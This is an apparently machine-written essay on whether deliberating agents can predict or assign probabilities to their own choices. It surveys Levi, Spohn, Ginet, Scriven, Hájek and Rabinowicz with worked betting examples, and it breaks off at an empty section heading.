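# Predicting One's Own Choices: Whether Deliberation Rules Out Prediction, and What Follows for AI Developers and Governments

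## What it means to predict a choice you are still making

Some philosophers of action and some decision theorists, who study rational choice formally, argue that a person who is still deciding what to do cannot, or should not, assign probabilities to the things she might choose. In their view, she can estimate how likely it is to rain, or how likely her brother is to quit his job, but while her own choice is open she has to make it rather than forecast it. Isaac Levi, a philosopher at Columbia University, coined the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction" for this thesis, which philosophers have debated since around 1960.

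Suppose a teacher, Ruth, has a job offer from a school in another town and must answer by Friday. On Tuesday someone asks what she is going to do. Ruth might say "I will probably take it", "I intend to take it", or, if the head of the new school is asking, "I promise to take it". All three statements are about Ruth taking the job, but they differ in what supports them and in what it would mean if she didn't take it.

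A prediction is a view of what will happen, based on evidence. Ruth's evidence might be that she has accepted every such offer before, or that her sister, who knows her well, is sure she will go. If she then declines, the prediction was an error. (The word "probably" complicates this a little. As Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, points out, a flat prediction is true or false, while a judgement of probability is neither. One refusal does not refute "probably", though a long run of them would discredit it.)

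An intention is a settled view of what one will do, based on reasons for doing it. The higher salary and the shorter commute are reasons to take the job, and Ruth can form an intention based on them without asking how people like her usually behave. If she declines on Friday, she has changed her mind, but she was not mistaken on Tuesday about what she intended then.

A commitment is an undertaking that gives others a claim on the agent or means the agent will lose something by changing their mind. Once Ruth has promised, the school can stop interviewing and can complain if she backs out. A non-refundable deposit on a flat near the school would also commit her, but only because she would lose the money if she changed her mind. Declining after a promise is a breach, however good her reasons.

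In *Prediction and Decision*, the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi (2026) distinguishes prediction from decision by the question each one answers. A tennis player who predicts that she will lose has asked whether she will, and has looked at her opponent's form. A player who decides to throw the match also expects to lose, but she has asked whether to lose and considered what she would gain by it. Hieronymi also argues that a prediction can never take the place of a decision. She imagines neuroscientists who have put a chip in your brain and tell you, credibly, that at lunchtime they will make you decide to go for a walk. You predict the walk, but you do not go walking on purpose until you decide to, and you will decide by thinking about what is good about a walk, not about the evidence that you will take one.

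In ordinary English, "I'm going to take it" can express a prediction, an intention or a commitment, and the listener has to work out which from the context.

### Options, credences and bets

Deliberation is weighing reasons for and against options to choose one. An option is an action the agent believes is open to her and would carry out if she chose to. In *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, Tomis Kapitan (1986) describes a hiker who stops at a fork in the path. When a companion questions him, the hiker says he can take either branch, depending on which he chooses, but cannot yet say which he will take because he has not made up his mind. Kapitan contrasts him with Nadia, who is in an ice cream shop. She would eat the chocolate ice cream if she chose to, but she dislikes the taste, knows it would give her a rash, and believes these facts will stop her from choosing it.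 Chocolate is no longer an open alternative for her, even though nobody is preventing her from ordering it.

A credence is a person's confidence in a claim, expressed as a probability from 0 (she is sure it is false) to 1 (she is sure it is true). An act credence is her credence that she will take a particular option she is still considering. The central question, as Liu and Price (2019) put it in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, is whether someone can believe she is 70% likely to do something while she is choosing whether to do it.

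On its stronger reading, the slogan rules out any act credence at all, including an even split between two options. So "prediction" here covers more than the word usually does. Alan Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, notes that he can give each of a million lottery tickets a credence of one in a million without predicting a winner.

Philosophers have long used bets to measure credences. Frank Ramsey, who worked out the idea in the 1920s, remarked that anyone who goes to the station is in effect betting that a train will run. Wlodek Rabinowicz gives an example in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002). A bet costs 90 and pays 200 if some event happens, and the agent finds it fair, meaning that she is equally willing to buy or sell it. Her betting rate for the event is the fair price divided by the payout, which is 90/200, or 0.45. If a credence is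 a betting rate, her credence in the event is also 0.45.

The reason for matching the two lies in expected utility. Utility is a number for how much a person values a result, and for small sums of money one can treat it as the money itself. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible results, with each result weighted by its probability. Say the event is rain on Saturday. A buyer who wins is 110 better off (the 200 less the price of 90), and a buyer who loses is 90 worse off. With a credence of 0.45 in rain, the expected utility of buying is

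0.45 × 110 + 0.55 × (−90) = 49.5 − 49.5 = 0.

Selling also has an expected value of zero, so she is indifferent between buying and selling. If her credence were 0.6, the same purchase would be worth 66 − 36 = 30 to her, and she would be indifferent only at a price of 120.

Another advantage of tying credences to bets is that it gives people a reason to make their credences follow the rules of probability. If someone's betting rates break those rules, a bookmaker can sell her a set of bets, each of which she considers fair, that together lose her money whatever happens. But the method assumes that betting on an event doesn't affect whether it happens. Ruth can win a bet that she will take the job by taking it. In 1977 the German philosopher Wolfgang Spohn used this difficulty to argue that someone in her position has no credence about whether she will take the job.

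The usual rule in decision theory is to choose an option with the highest expected utility. An option is admissible if the rules of rational choice permit it. If taking the job has an expected utility of 70 for Ruth and staying put has 50, both are options but only taking the job is admissible.

### The weak thesis and the strong thesis

The slogan conflates two claims that Rabinowicz separates. The weak thesis is that a deliberating agent cannot be certain which option she will take. The strong thesis is that she has, or should have, no act credences, meaning no degrees of belief about which option she will take. If Ruth is still weighing the offer on Tuesday and gives a probability of 0.8 to taking it, her credence is compatible with the weak thesis but conflicts with the strong one.

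Rabinowicz states the weak thesis as the claim that the agent gives none of her options a probability of one or zero. Levi thinks this is slightly wrong, because giving something a probability of zero does not always mean being certain that it will not happen. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the probability that the share of heads fails to settle at one half is zero, yet this is logically possible. Levi's version requires only that every option remain a serious possibility, meaning that it is compatible with everything the agent fully believes. Ruth may still be certain that she will either accept or decline. The difference between the versions hardly matters for a choice like hers, with two options.

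Much more depends on the words "has, or should have". Spohn called the idea of probabilities for things under one's own control absurd. Hájek takes his opponents to be saying that act credences are irrational. Levi, the thesis's best-known defender, takes a more careful position. He allows that a deliberating person could have act credences, but says that they would be useless to her deliberation and that she must not use them to work out what her options are worth. Rabinowicz mentions an even milder reading, on which Ruth has the credence when she is merely thinking about herself but sets it aside when she is choosing. It matters which of these claims an argument is meant to support, because showing that act credences are useless does not show that nobody has them.

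Even the strong thesis applies only to an agent's predictions of her own choice. Ruth's sister and the school can still assign a probability of 0.8 to Ruth's taking the job. Hájek finds this odd, since Ruth usually has the same evidence they do, plus some private evidence, such as a slight leaning she has noticed in herself.

Most versions of the thesis also apply only to the choice the agent is making now. Levi lets an agent predict her later choices just as she predicts other people's. Frederic Schick, however, who holds the weak thesis, extends it to choices the agent expects to face later.

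Someone who is deliberating can also assign probabilities to outcomes conditional on her acts. Suppose Ruth gives 0.7 to being happy in the new job if she takes it, and that being happy there is worth 100 to her and being unhappy is worth 0. Taking the job then has an expected utility of 70, and she can work this out without any credence that she will take it. Liu and Price quote Ramsey making the general point that one can have a degree of belief in p given q without a definite degree of belief in q. A conditional forecast likewise describes what will happen if someone makes a particular choice, without giving a probability that they will make it.

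The protection for conditional probabilities has a price, though. Suppose Ruth gives 0.9 to selling her house if she takes the job and 0.1 to selling it if she does not. If she also had a plain credence that she will sell, anyone could recover her act credence from it by a formula that Rabinowicz sets out:

P(take) = [P(sell) − P(sell if not take)] / [P(sell if take) − P(sell if not take)].

With a credence of 0.58 in selling, this gives (0.58 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.6. So if Ruth is not allowed an act credence, she is not allowed a plain credence about the house either, or about anything else whose probability depends on her choice. Some combinations of conditional credences also fix an act credence. If she also had credences for taking the job given a sale and given no sale, the four conditional credences would normally determine the probability of her taking it.

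Spohn and Levi accept that the strong thesis extends in this way, but Hájek considers this a drawback. In his example, a man is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. The strong thesis is more demanding than its slogan suggests, because it implies that he can have no opinion about how likely she is to worry until he has chosen.

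### Who holds which view

The American philosopher Carl Ginet gave an early and influential statement of the weak thesis in 1962, arguing that it is conceptually impossible to know what one's decision will be before making it. Kapitan (1984), in *Can God Make up His Mind?*, an article on whether an all-knowing being could decide anything, reports Ginet's view that deciding means passing from uncertainty into a kind of knowledge. Kapitan is only half persuaded. He thinks the hiker's "I've not yet made up my mind" shows that a deliberator feels uncertain, but that a person can have a belief she is not attending to. Levi and the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey also accept versions of the weak thesis.

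Hieronymi rejects the claim that deliberating about a choice rules out predicting it. She argues that you can be certain you will take a job, because you know what you care about and what will convince you, and still have the decision to make. A defender of the claim can answer that if you are certain, you have already decided. She replies with a case in which the certainty comes from someone else. Your closest friend is sure that you will adopt a child, and you trust your friend's judgement. You are therefore confident that you will adopt, but you have not decided to, because you do not yet see the reasons in the way your friend expects you will.

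Spohn, from 1977, and Levi, from 1989, are the main defenders of the strong thesis. Rabinowicz, Hájek and the decision theorist James Joyce oppose it, and Joyce argued in 2002 that deliberation "mandates" beliefs about one's own acts. The two camps may be closer than they sound, since Liu and Price think that Joyce and Levi differ mainly over whether to count an intention as a kind of belief. In *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), Katia Vavova objects that Hájek never considers the most plausible version of the view he attacks. She takes the puzzle to be whether a deliberating person can rationally take account of evidence about what she is likely to do.

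Nearly all of these examples involve one person making a decision. Hájek remarks that if the strong thesis holds at all, it should also cover groups that deliberate, and that it seems especially implausible for them. When an organisation publishes a self-forecast, a statement about what it will do, it can also help make that forecast come true, so readers need to know whether the statement rests on evidence, a plan or a pledge.

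## 1958 to 1970: Ginet's argument that a decision cannot be known in advance

Carl Ginet's "Can the Will Be Caused?" (*Philosophical Review*, 1962) uses the weak thesis to support a much bigger claim. Ginet argues that because people cannot know their own decisions in advance, decisions have no causes. Several philosophers who accept his premise reject this conclusion.

### Certainty from evidence and certainty from deciding

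Four years before Ginet's article, Stuart Hampshire and H. L. A. Hart's *Decision, Intention and Certainty* (1958) distinguished two ways of being certain about one's own future. Suppose Ruth gets seasick on every crossing. From this evidence, she can be certain that she will feel ill on Saturday's ferry, and so can her sister. If Ruth has decided to take the ferry, she can also be certain that she will be on board, but this certainty comes from having made up her mind, not from studying her past behaviour.

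Later writers mostly kept this view. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* takes it as agreed that a decision ends deliberation and implies a belief about what one will do. It cites Hampshire and Hart, and the Oxford philosopher David Pears, for discussion. So while Ruth is still deliberating, she lacks the certainty that comes from deciding, but it is less clear why she should also lack the certainty that comes from evidence.

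The economist G. L. S. Shackle, whom Rabinowicz lists among the holders of the weak thesis, also linked choice to uncertainty in the 1950s. Shackle held that a person chooses among courses of action that she can only imagine, and that she must imagine their consequences too, because she cannot observe the results of something she has not done. If she knew exactly what would follow from each course, he thought, she would take the one whose results she most wanted. But not knowing what an option will lead to is different from not knowing which option one will choose. Ruth might know exactly how each job would turn out and still be undecided, or she might know which job she will choose without knowing how it will turn out.

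### The argument in steps

Ginet's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. To decide is to settle what one will do, so a person with a decision still to make does not yet know what she will do.
2. If she knew what she was going to decide, she would know what she was going to do, and would have nothing left to settle.
3. So nobody can know what she will decide before she decides it.
4. If decisions had causes, a person could in principle learn about the causes of her decision and work out from them what she would decide.
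5. So decisions do not have causes.

Ginet argues that the nature of deciding prevents people from knowing their decisions in advance, so better evidence would not help. His argument concerns only knowledge, so Ruth can still have a credence of 0.8.

### Whether knowing leaves anything to decide

Ruth's record of accepting such offers is evidence about what she will do on Friday, even while she is still deliberating. If the evidence were good enough for her to know what she will do, she might have nothing left to decide, but that wouldn't show that she cannot know.

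Ginet's defenders can fill the gap by pointing out that Ruth claims to know she will *decide* to take the job. If knowing this leaves her nothing to decide, she won't decide anything, so her prediction is false and she never had the knowledge. But this reply assumes that she keeps the knowledge until Friday. She might know on Tuesday, forget on Wednesday, and make up her mind on Friday in the ordinary way. The reply also assumes that knowing what she will do settles whether to do it, which Hieronymi denies, citing her cases of people who are certain before they decide.

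Ginet's critics in the 1960s, among them Canfield, Cox and Stocker, attacked the claim directly. Kapitan reviews their objections and finds most of them inconclusive. Some rely on the fact that we can foresee other people's decisions, but Ginet's claim is about one's own. Others show only that a person can know what she would decide if something happened. Stocker's case is harder to dismiss. A man who hates winter sports is engaged to a woman who loves skiing. He knows his tastes will come to resemble hers, and so knows he will decide to go skiing next winter. Kapitan wonders whether the man really knows that he will change, and whether he is so eager to please her that he already intends to go.

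Kapitan gives a similar answer to an example from the philosopher Philip Quinn. In the example, Smith knows that if White invites him to a concert tomorrow, he will decide to go. He then learns that White will invite him, and infers that he will decide to go. According to Kapitan, Smith makes his decision when he draws this inference. Tomorrow he will only "rehearse" it, like someone who decides at night to go swimming at nine and thinks of the plan again on waking.

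This is plausible for Smith. But if a defender of Ginet may answer every case of foreknowledge by saying that the person must already have decided, no case could count against Ginet's claim. Kapitan seems aware of the problem. He doubts that the claim is a law of decision-making and says that the matter needs more psychological investigation.

The encyclopedia entry *Self-Prediction* defends a narrower claim, that nobody can have *causal* knowledge of her own decision in advance. The claim does not cover evidence that makes a decision merely likely. Ruth, for example, might know everything about the past and all the relevant causal laws, and certain circumstances might be causally sufficient for her to decide to take the job. To know that those circumstances are sufficient, she must also know that no contrary causes are at work. Her own prediction could be such a cause, because she may react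 to it.

If nobody can decide to do what she already knows she will do, a God who has always known the whole future can never decide anything. Kapitan defends this conclusion without relying on Ginet. He argues that deciding requires regarding more than one option as open given everything one knows, which an all-knowing being could never do. Hunt (1997), in *Two Problems with Knowing the Future*, describes the general worry that a person puts part of the future beyond her own agency by believing how it will turn out.

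### From what the agent cannot know to what has no cause

Even if Ginet is right that nobody can know her own decision in advance, it doesn't follow that decisions lack causes. To reach that conclusion, Ginet also needs the premise that if an event has causes, the person concerned could use them to foresee it.

Dreamless sleep is a counterexample to the general principle behind this premise, that a person can know any fact about herself that has a cause. Ruth cannot know that she is in a dreamless sleep, because she would have to be awake to know it. Her sister can know it by looking at her, and the sleep has ordinary causes. Sorensen (1984), in *Uncaused decisions and pre-decisional blindspots*, uses the term "blindspots" for truths that a particular person cannot know, though others may. If Ruth's decision on Friday is a blindspot for her on Tuesday, that is because of her position, and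 her sister may still be able to work out what will cause her to accept. The argument in *Self-Prediction* raises the same problem for Ginet. It assumes that the decision has a sufficient cause and concludes that the person deciding cannot know this. If that reasoning is sound, a decision can have a cause and still be unknowable to the person who will make it.

Alvin Goldman accepted one half of Ginet's argument without the other. Kapitan cites Goldman's 1970 book *A Theory of Human Action* for the view that a deliberating person cannot know which option she will take. But in 1968 Goldman had argued that people could live in a world where earlier causes determine everything they do and where someone has written it all down in advance. Futility Closet's *Future Perfect* (2012) reprints part of his story about a man who finds such a book and plans to prove one of its entries wrong. The man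 falls into a daydream, comes to at 3:21, and thinks he has already succeeded because he remembers the entry as being for 3:19. When he checks, he finds that he misremembered the time and that the book is right, because he is reading the words "He is reading this sentence" under 3:21.

Rabinowicz lists Pears, along with Goldman, among those who hold some version of the weak thesis. The paper Rabinowicz cites, "Predicting and Deciding", appeared in a 1968 collection, but according to the British Academy's *Philosophical Lectures* page, Pears gave it as a lecture in 1964, two years after Ginet's article.

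A weaker claim may be easier to defend. Kapitan reports Richard Taylor's view that a person who deliberates must assume that the choice is up to her, and that she could not assume this if she thought the choice resulted from earlier conditions beyond her control. This is a claim about what she must believe, and that belief might be false. Kapitan also suggests that she can deliberate without the belief, by regarding her options as open relative to what she knows, meaning that nothing she is aware of settles which one she will choose. A determinist can consistently think this while choosing from a menu.

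The Finnish philosopher G. H. von Wright took nearly the opposite view from Ginet. In a passage that Information Philosopher's *G. H. von Wright* quotes, he allows that the result of an action may also have a sufficient cause, as long as the agent has not foreseen that cause at work. He therefore asks whether the very concept of action is "rooted in our ignorance of causes". On that view, action and causation can coexist because the agent is ignorant of the cause, whereas Ginet treats the agent's ignorance as a sign that there is no cause.

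Ginet continued to hold that a free action need not have a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* lists his later work among the most fully developed of these "noncausal" theories. They need support other than the argument from foreknowledge, because even if its earlier steps are correct, a person's ignorance of what they will decide does not show that the decision has no cause.

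### People who set out to defy a prediction

Goldman's daydreamer fails because he loses track of the time. Someone more careful would be harder to predict, but that difficulty arises only when a person finds out about a prediction and reacts to it. It has little to do with Ginet's claim, which covers anyone with a decision to make.

Donald MacKay, a physicist who studied the brain, made a version of this point in the 1960s. He argued that even if a scientist could tell from Ruth's brain what she was about to choose, Ruth would not have to accept the prediction before she made up her mind, because believing it would change the brain state on which the scientist relied. This argument applies even if Ruth has no wish to defy the prediction. Michael Scriven, in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), considered a person who does want to prove the predictor wrong, and called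 such a person "contrapredictive".

Suppose Ruth will decline a job if someone tells her she will take it, and will take it if someone tells her she will decline. Let 1 stand for taking the job, 0 for declining it, and p for the announced prediction. Ruth then does 1 − p. The prediction is correct only if p = 1 − p, which would make p ½, and that is neither of the available answers. No prediction announced to Ruth can be correct, however much the predictor knows about her.

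Ruth's sister doesn't have this problem. She hears the announcement, knows Ruth will defy it, and writes the opposite prediction on a piece of paper that she keeps in her pocket. Her prediction is right because Ruth doesn't know about it. If her sister reads it out, Ruth faces two contradictory predictions and can falsify only one. Scriven notes that, in general, a person can falsify one fewer prediction than she has options.

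But Scriven thought that a prediction could fail even if it was kept secret. Suppose Ruth knows what information the predictor has and has time to work out what follows from it. Suppose also that surprising the predictor is worth more to her than the difference between her best and worst options. (If the new job is worth 70 to her and staying put 50, the surprise must be worth more than 20.) Then Ruth can work out any prediction the information supports and do something else. So the information cannot support a correct prediction, and the predictor can only guess. Scriven thought Ruth's choice could still have a cause, which people could discover afterwards and use to explain the choice.

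In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson found that this argument has a hidden assumption, which is that the predictor and Ruth can both finish their calculations. The predictor has to work out what Ruth will do, including how her own calculations will affect her choice. Ruth has to duplicate his work so that she can do the opposite of what he predicts. But suppose the predictor needs to do more steps than Ruth does, and Ruth needs to do more steps than the predictor does. A faster computer can put either of them ahead, but not both. The predictor can be right if Ruth runs out of time, but he has to guess if he runs out himself.

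Scriven's argument still shows that for any given predictor there could be a person whom that predictor cannot predict. But he wanted to show something much stronger, that there could be a person whom no predictor can predict. Lewis and Richardson argue that giving Ruth unlimited time doesn't establish the stronger claim, because the predictor could have unlimited time too, and then neither might ever finish. I think this objection succeeds against the argument about secret predictions.

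 It does not affect announced predictions, because Ruth needs no calculation to do the opposite of what someone has just told her.

### Forecasts that give a probability

Someone can try to defy a prediction even if it is stated as a probability. Amanda Askell's *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes a machine that predicts people's actions with 99% accuracy when they haven't seen its predictions. Bob, a rebel, tries to avoid any action that the machine rates at 50% or more and to do any action that it rates lower. If researchers show Bob the prediction, either the machine is wrong about him or he fails to rebel. Askell compares this with the halting problem in computer science, where assuming that a program can tell whether any given program will ever stop leads to a similar contradiction.

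Askell concludes that deliberation may limit prediction without crowding it out. Bob and other people can often predict what he will do, but not always. Unlike the limit in Levi's slogan, this one applies to other people's predictions as well as Bob's own. Askell doesn't find it very worrying, since it is hardly surprising that predictions can fail when they affect what they predict. She adds that Bob may be unable to rebel against his own prediction, because he may be unable to avoid forming an accurate belief between making up his mind and acting.

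Bob's rule depends on a jump at 50%, and the forum post *Fixed points and free will* points out that defying every announced probability requires such a jump. Suppose Ruth is contrary in a more gradual way, so that when someone announces a probability p that she will take the job, her actual chance of taking it is 0.9 − 0.8p. An announcement of 0.9 makes her chance 0.18, but an announcement of 0.5 makes it 0.5, and so is correct. If a person's response has no jumps, at least one announcement will be correct, though it may not be very informative.

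The same mathematics applies to forecasts about groups. The economist Herbert Simon showed that a pollster can sometimes publish an accurate election forecast by allowing in advance for its effect on how people vote. Scriven replied that this fails if enough voters switch sides as soon as a forecast shows their candidate winning. Suppose 54% would vote for a candidate unless a forecast showed her winning, in which case 8% of the electorate would desert her. A forecast above 50% brings her vote down to 46%, and a forecast of 50% or less leaves it at 54%, so every published figure is wrong. If only 3% would desert her, the pollster can publish 51% and be right.

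## 1977: Spohn's case against act credences, and Rabinowicz's answers

Ginet's argument was about knowledge, so it left Ruth free to give a probability of 0.8 to taking the job. Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, argued that a theory of her choice should not credit her with even that much. He was comparing four formal theories of choice, all of which use the rule of maximising expected utility. He wanted to know which of them best represents what a person believes and wants when she chooses, and one of his tests was whether the theory includes probabilities for her own acts. In his view an adequate theory must not contain any, "explicitly or implicitly". (He allows trivial exceptions, such as the probability of 1 that she takes the job given that she takes it.)

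### Theories with and without probabilities for acts

Leonard Savage's 1954 theory separates states of the world, consequences and acts. States are facts that the agent cannot influence, such as whether it will rain. Consequences are the results she cares about, such as getting wet. An act fixes which consequence she gets in each state. If Ruth leaves her umbrella at home, she gets wet if it rains and has her hands free if it doesn't. She needs credences about the weather and utilities for the consequences, but not a credence about whether she will leave the umbrella at home.

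Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory removes this separation. Jeffrey pointed out that people can both expect rain tomorrow and hope for it, so he saw no reason to keep the things they have beliefs about apart from the things they want. He treated states, consequences and acts as propositions and gave every proposition a probability, including "Ruth takes the job".

Levi thinks Jeffrey misunderstood Savage's distinction between acts and states. The same proposition can describe an act in one decision and a state in another. "Ruth takes the job" describes an act when Ruth is deciding, but a state when the head of the new school is deciding whether to interview more people. On this reading, Savage's theory only restricts which propositions Ruth should assign probabilities to while she is making a particular choice.

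Spohn agreed with Jeffrey that Savage's theory was too narrow. Whether Ruth will be happy next year depends partly on her choice and partly on things she doesn't know, and Savage's theory requires her to identify states that, together with her choice, determine for certain whether she will be. Spohn preferred a theory that Peter Fishburn had published in 1964. In it, Ruth has one set of probabilities for what will happen if she takes the job and another for what will happen if she stays, and there are no separate states.

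Textbooks usually define the probability of E given A as the probability of both divided by the probability of A. If A has no probability, this ratio is undefined. Fishburn avoids the problem by starting from conditional probabilities instead of deriving them. Rabinowicz sees nothing wrong with this if someone could fill the gaps in Ruth's credences without breaking the rules of probability.

However, the theory is harder to connect to behaviour. Savage had shown how to work out a person's probabilities and utilities from her preferences, which Spohn compares to drawing a rabbit out of a hat. Working out a separate set of probabilities for every act would mean "pulling an elephant out of the hat". Spohn accepted this difficulty because he regarded credences as theoretical notions, which can be meaningful even if they can't be defined in terms of observable behaviour.

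*A note on the kinematics of preference* (Jeffrey, 1977), a reply to Spohn, appeared directly after his article in the same journal. Spohn later summed up their disagreement as a clash of intuitions. He found it very odd to assign probabilities to one's own acts, while Jeffrey thought people can predict their own behaviour about as well or as badly as any other future event.

### How a forecast of an outcome implies a probability for an act

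A theory can contain act credences without mentioning them, because of the formula for working out Ruth's act credence from her credence about selling her house. To see where the formula comes from, suppose A is Ruth's taking the job and E is her old school's advertising for a new teacher this summer. She gives E a probability of 0.8 if she leaves and 0.3 if she stays, since a colleague might retire anyway. The school will advertise either after she leaves or after she stays, so the rules of probability require that

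P(E) = P(A) × P(E given A) + [1 − P(A)] × P(E given not-A).

Subtracting P(E given not-A) from both sides leaves P(A) multiplied by the difference between the two conditional probabilities. Dividing by that difference gives

P(A) = [P(E) − P(E given not-A)] / [P(E given A) − P(E given not-A)].

If Ruth's credence in E is 0.5, then P(A) = (0.5 − 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.4. She may never have asked herself how likely she is to take the job, but her other three credences commit her to 0.4.

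If Ruth gives only a range for E, say 0.45 to 0.55, the formula gives a range of 0.3 to 0.5 for A. The answer becomes less reliable as her choice makes less difference to the outcome. An error of 0.05 in P(E) changes P(A) by 0.1 when the conditional probabilities are 0.8 and 0.3, but by 0.5 when they are 0.6 and 0.5. If the two conditional probabilities are equal, the formula divides by zero, and we can infer nothing about her choice from the forecast.

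Spohn concluded that if a theory gives someone a plain credence in an event, it assumes that she considers the event independent of her acts. He used this against the theory of R. Duncan Luce and David Krantz, who had tried to improve on Savage by letting acts influence which states occur. Taking the plane, for example, rules out a car crash on the way. But Luce and Krantz also gave those states plain probabilities, and so, by the formula, they gave probabilities to acts. Spohn's verdict, which his article's title refers to, was that they did go beyond Savage, but only in how they treat utilities, because they let the worth of a consequence depend on the state in which it occurs.

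### Betting on your own acts

Spohn gave two arguments for leaving out act credences. The more concrete one is about bets. In *Grundlagen der Entscheidungstheorie* (*Foundations of Decision Theory*, 1978), he imagines that someone offers him money to see a certain film, on the condition that he pays a penalty if he accepts but doesn't go. He would probably accept for 30 marks and refuse for 3. He wouldn't care about the size of the penalty in either case, because if he accepted, he would simply go. He admits that "bet" is hardly the right word for such an arrangement.

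Rabinowicz works the argument out with numbers. Suppose Ruth can spend the evening at a film, which is worth 20 to her, or at dinner with a friend, which is worth 24. Someone offers her a bet that costs 10 and pays 15 if she goes to the film. If she buys the bet and goes, she gains 5, so the evening is worth 25 to her, more than dinner. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 would gain her only 2, making the film evening worth 22, so she should turn that bet down and have dinner.

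Each bet costs two thirds of its payout. If Ruth's betting rate for the film were above two thirds, she should buy both bets, and if it were below, she should buy neither. But she should buy only one, because the decision depends on her net gain, so no single betting rate describes her behaviour. If a credence is a betting rate, she has no credence about going to the film.

Rabinowicz objects that this assumes Ruth is certain she will go if she buys the bet. Let q be her credence that she will. If she buys the bet that costs 10, she has an evening worth 25 with probability q. Otherwise she has dinner and loses her 10, which leaves her with 14. The expected utility of buying is

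25q + 14(1 − q) = 14 + 11q,

and this is more than 24 only if q is above 10/11, or about 0.91. For a bet that costs 100 and pays 105, the net gain is also 5, but q would have to be above 100/101, or about 0.99. Once Ruth has any doubt about what she will do, the amount she could lose matters as well as the amount she could gain.

Ledwig, in *The Rationality of Probabilities for Actions in Decision Theory*, makes a similar objection to the film example. If she owned little more than 10,000 marks, she would not stake 10,000 on seeing a film for a gain of 30, because something might prevent her from going. Spohn's answer is that he is discussing acts completely under the agent's control, and that a theory can treat an act that way by ignoring possible hindrances. Ledwig finds this unrealistic, and mentions the many people who try day after day to lose weight.

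Rabinowicz's objection holds even without hindrances. Ruth may be sure that nothing would stop her if she decided to go, but unsure whether she would decide to. Buying a bet on going to the film is a different act from deciding to go. She could rule out this doubt if she were certain that she would act rationally. But if she can also work out which act is rational, she will be certain what she will do, and the weak thesis says a deliberating person cannot be certain of that. Spohn's argument for the strong thesis would then work only if the weak thesis were false.

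### When the offer of a bet changes the probability

Rabinowicz then repairs the argument so that it no longer needs certainty. Before anyone offers Ruth a bet, she thinks she will probably have dinner, and gives the film a probability of, say, 0.2. Then someone offers her the bet that gains her 5. Since the film plus the gain is better than dinner, she thinks she will probably buy the bet and, if she does, probably go to the film. Her credence in going might rise to 0.8. Her betting rate is supposed to show her credence before the offer, but it can't do that if the offer changes her credence.

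This version is more convincing, but it seems to prove too much. Suppose someone offers Ruth a bet today that she will see a film next month. If she buys it, she will have an extra reason to see the film, so the offer raises her credence in that act as well. The same reasoning would then rule out credences about all her future choices, which is more than most defenders of the strong thesis want.

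The formula for act credences leads to the same problem. Buying the bet is one of Ruth's options today, and whether she sees the film next month depends partly on whether she buys the bet. Suppose her probability of seeing it is 0.9 if she buys the bet and 0.2 if she doesn't. If she also had a plain credence of 0.55 in seeing the film, she would have a credence of (0.55 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.5 in buying the bet, which the strong thesis forbids.

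A defender can avoid this result by imagining a bet that Ruth would forget as soon as she made it. The bet would still be in force, but she would hear about it only after the film. A forgotten bet gives her no reason to go, so offering it doesn't change her credence. Her betting rate for such bets can therefore measure what she expects to do next month.

Rabinowicz notes that if Ruth would forget the bet before choosing between tonight's film and dinner, the bet could measure her credence about that choice too, and the argument for the strong thesis would fail. The defender can reply that she has no time to forget if she has to decide about the bet and the film at the same moment. But then it is unclear whether she is making two choices or one choice among four combinations, such as buying the bet and having dinner. Levi based his own betting argument on the idea that she is making one choice.

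Rabinowicz accepts the reply about simultaneous choices and agrees that a deliberating person has no betting rates for her options. But he thinks this shows only that someone can have a credence without a corresponding betting rate. Bets can be a misleading guide to credences even about the weather. If a stranger offers Ruth a bet on rain, she may suspect that he has seen a better forecast and change her mind about the rain. Philosophers usually deal with this by imagining a bookmaker with no inside information, and they don't conclude that people have no credences about rain.

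Spohn cannot easily insist that a credence must be a betting rate, because he had said at the start of his article that credences are theoretical notions which need no definition in terms of observable behaviour. But he can fairly ask that act credences show themselves somehow. In the 1978 book, he says that anyone who believes in them has to explain how they do so, if not in bets.

### Betting commitments

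Rabinowicz answers this with what he calls a betting commitment. Ruth agrees to either buy or sell a bet on her going to the film, at a fixed price, and the other party decides which. If she knew she would be buying, she would have a reason to go, and if she knew she would be selling, she would have a reason to stay away. But she cannot even say how likely each is, so the commitment gives her no extra reason to go or stay away, and offering it does not change her credence.

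Suppose the bet pays 100 if she goes, and her credence in going is 0.4. At a price of 30, buying the bet has an expected utility of 0.4 × 100 − 30 = 10, and selling it has an expected utility of −10. At a price of 50, the expected utility is −10 for buying and 10 for selling. Both are 0 only at a price of 40.

Whether Ruth should accept depends on how a rational person chooses when she has no probabilities to rely on. Rabinowicz uses a cautious rule from Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin (1982). Ruth works out each option's expected utility under every probability she takes seriously, then chooses the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. Refusing the commitment is always worth 0. Accepting it at 30 or 50 could be worth as little as −10, so she refuses. At 40 it is worth 0 whichever side she has to take, so she is willing to accept.

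The same holds for any credence. If the price is C and the payout is S, buying is worth P(A) × S − C and selling is worth C − P(A) × S. Each is the negative of the other, so the lower one is below 0 unless C/S = P(A), when both are 0. The only price Ruth will accept, divided by the payout, is therefore her credence.

Rabinowicz doesn't recommend trying this in practice. People usually have some idea which side of a bet the other party wants, and if Ruth even slightly suspected that she would be buying, she would have a reason to go to the film. The result also depends on the cautious rule. Levi prefers a rule that first keeps every option with the highest expected utility under some permitted probability, then chooses from these the one whose worst possible outcome is least bad. If Ruth accepts the commitment at 40, she could buy and then not go, losing 40, or sell and then go, losing 60.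 If she refuses, she loses nothing. Under Levi's rule, she would therefore refuse at 40, as she would at 30 or 50, and no one could infer her credence from her refusals.

The calculation also assumes that Ruth has a credence of 0.4, so it can't prove to someone like Spohn that she has one. It does meet his demand for an explanation of how an act credence could show up in behaviour, though only in unusual conditions.

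### Whether act credences are any use

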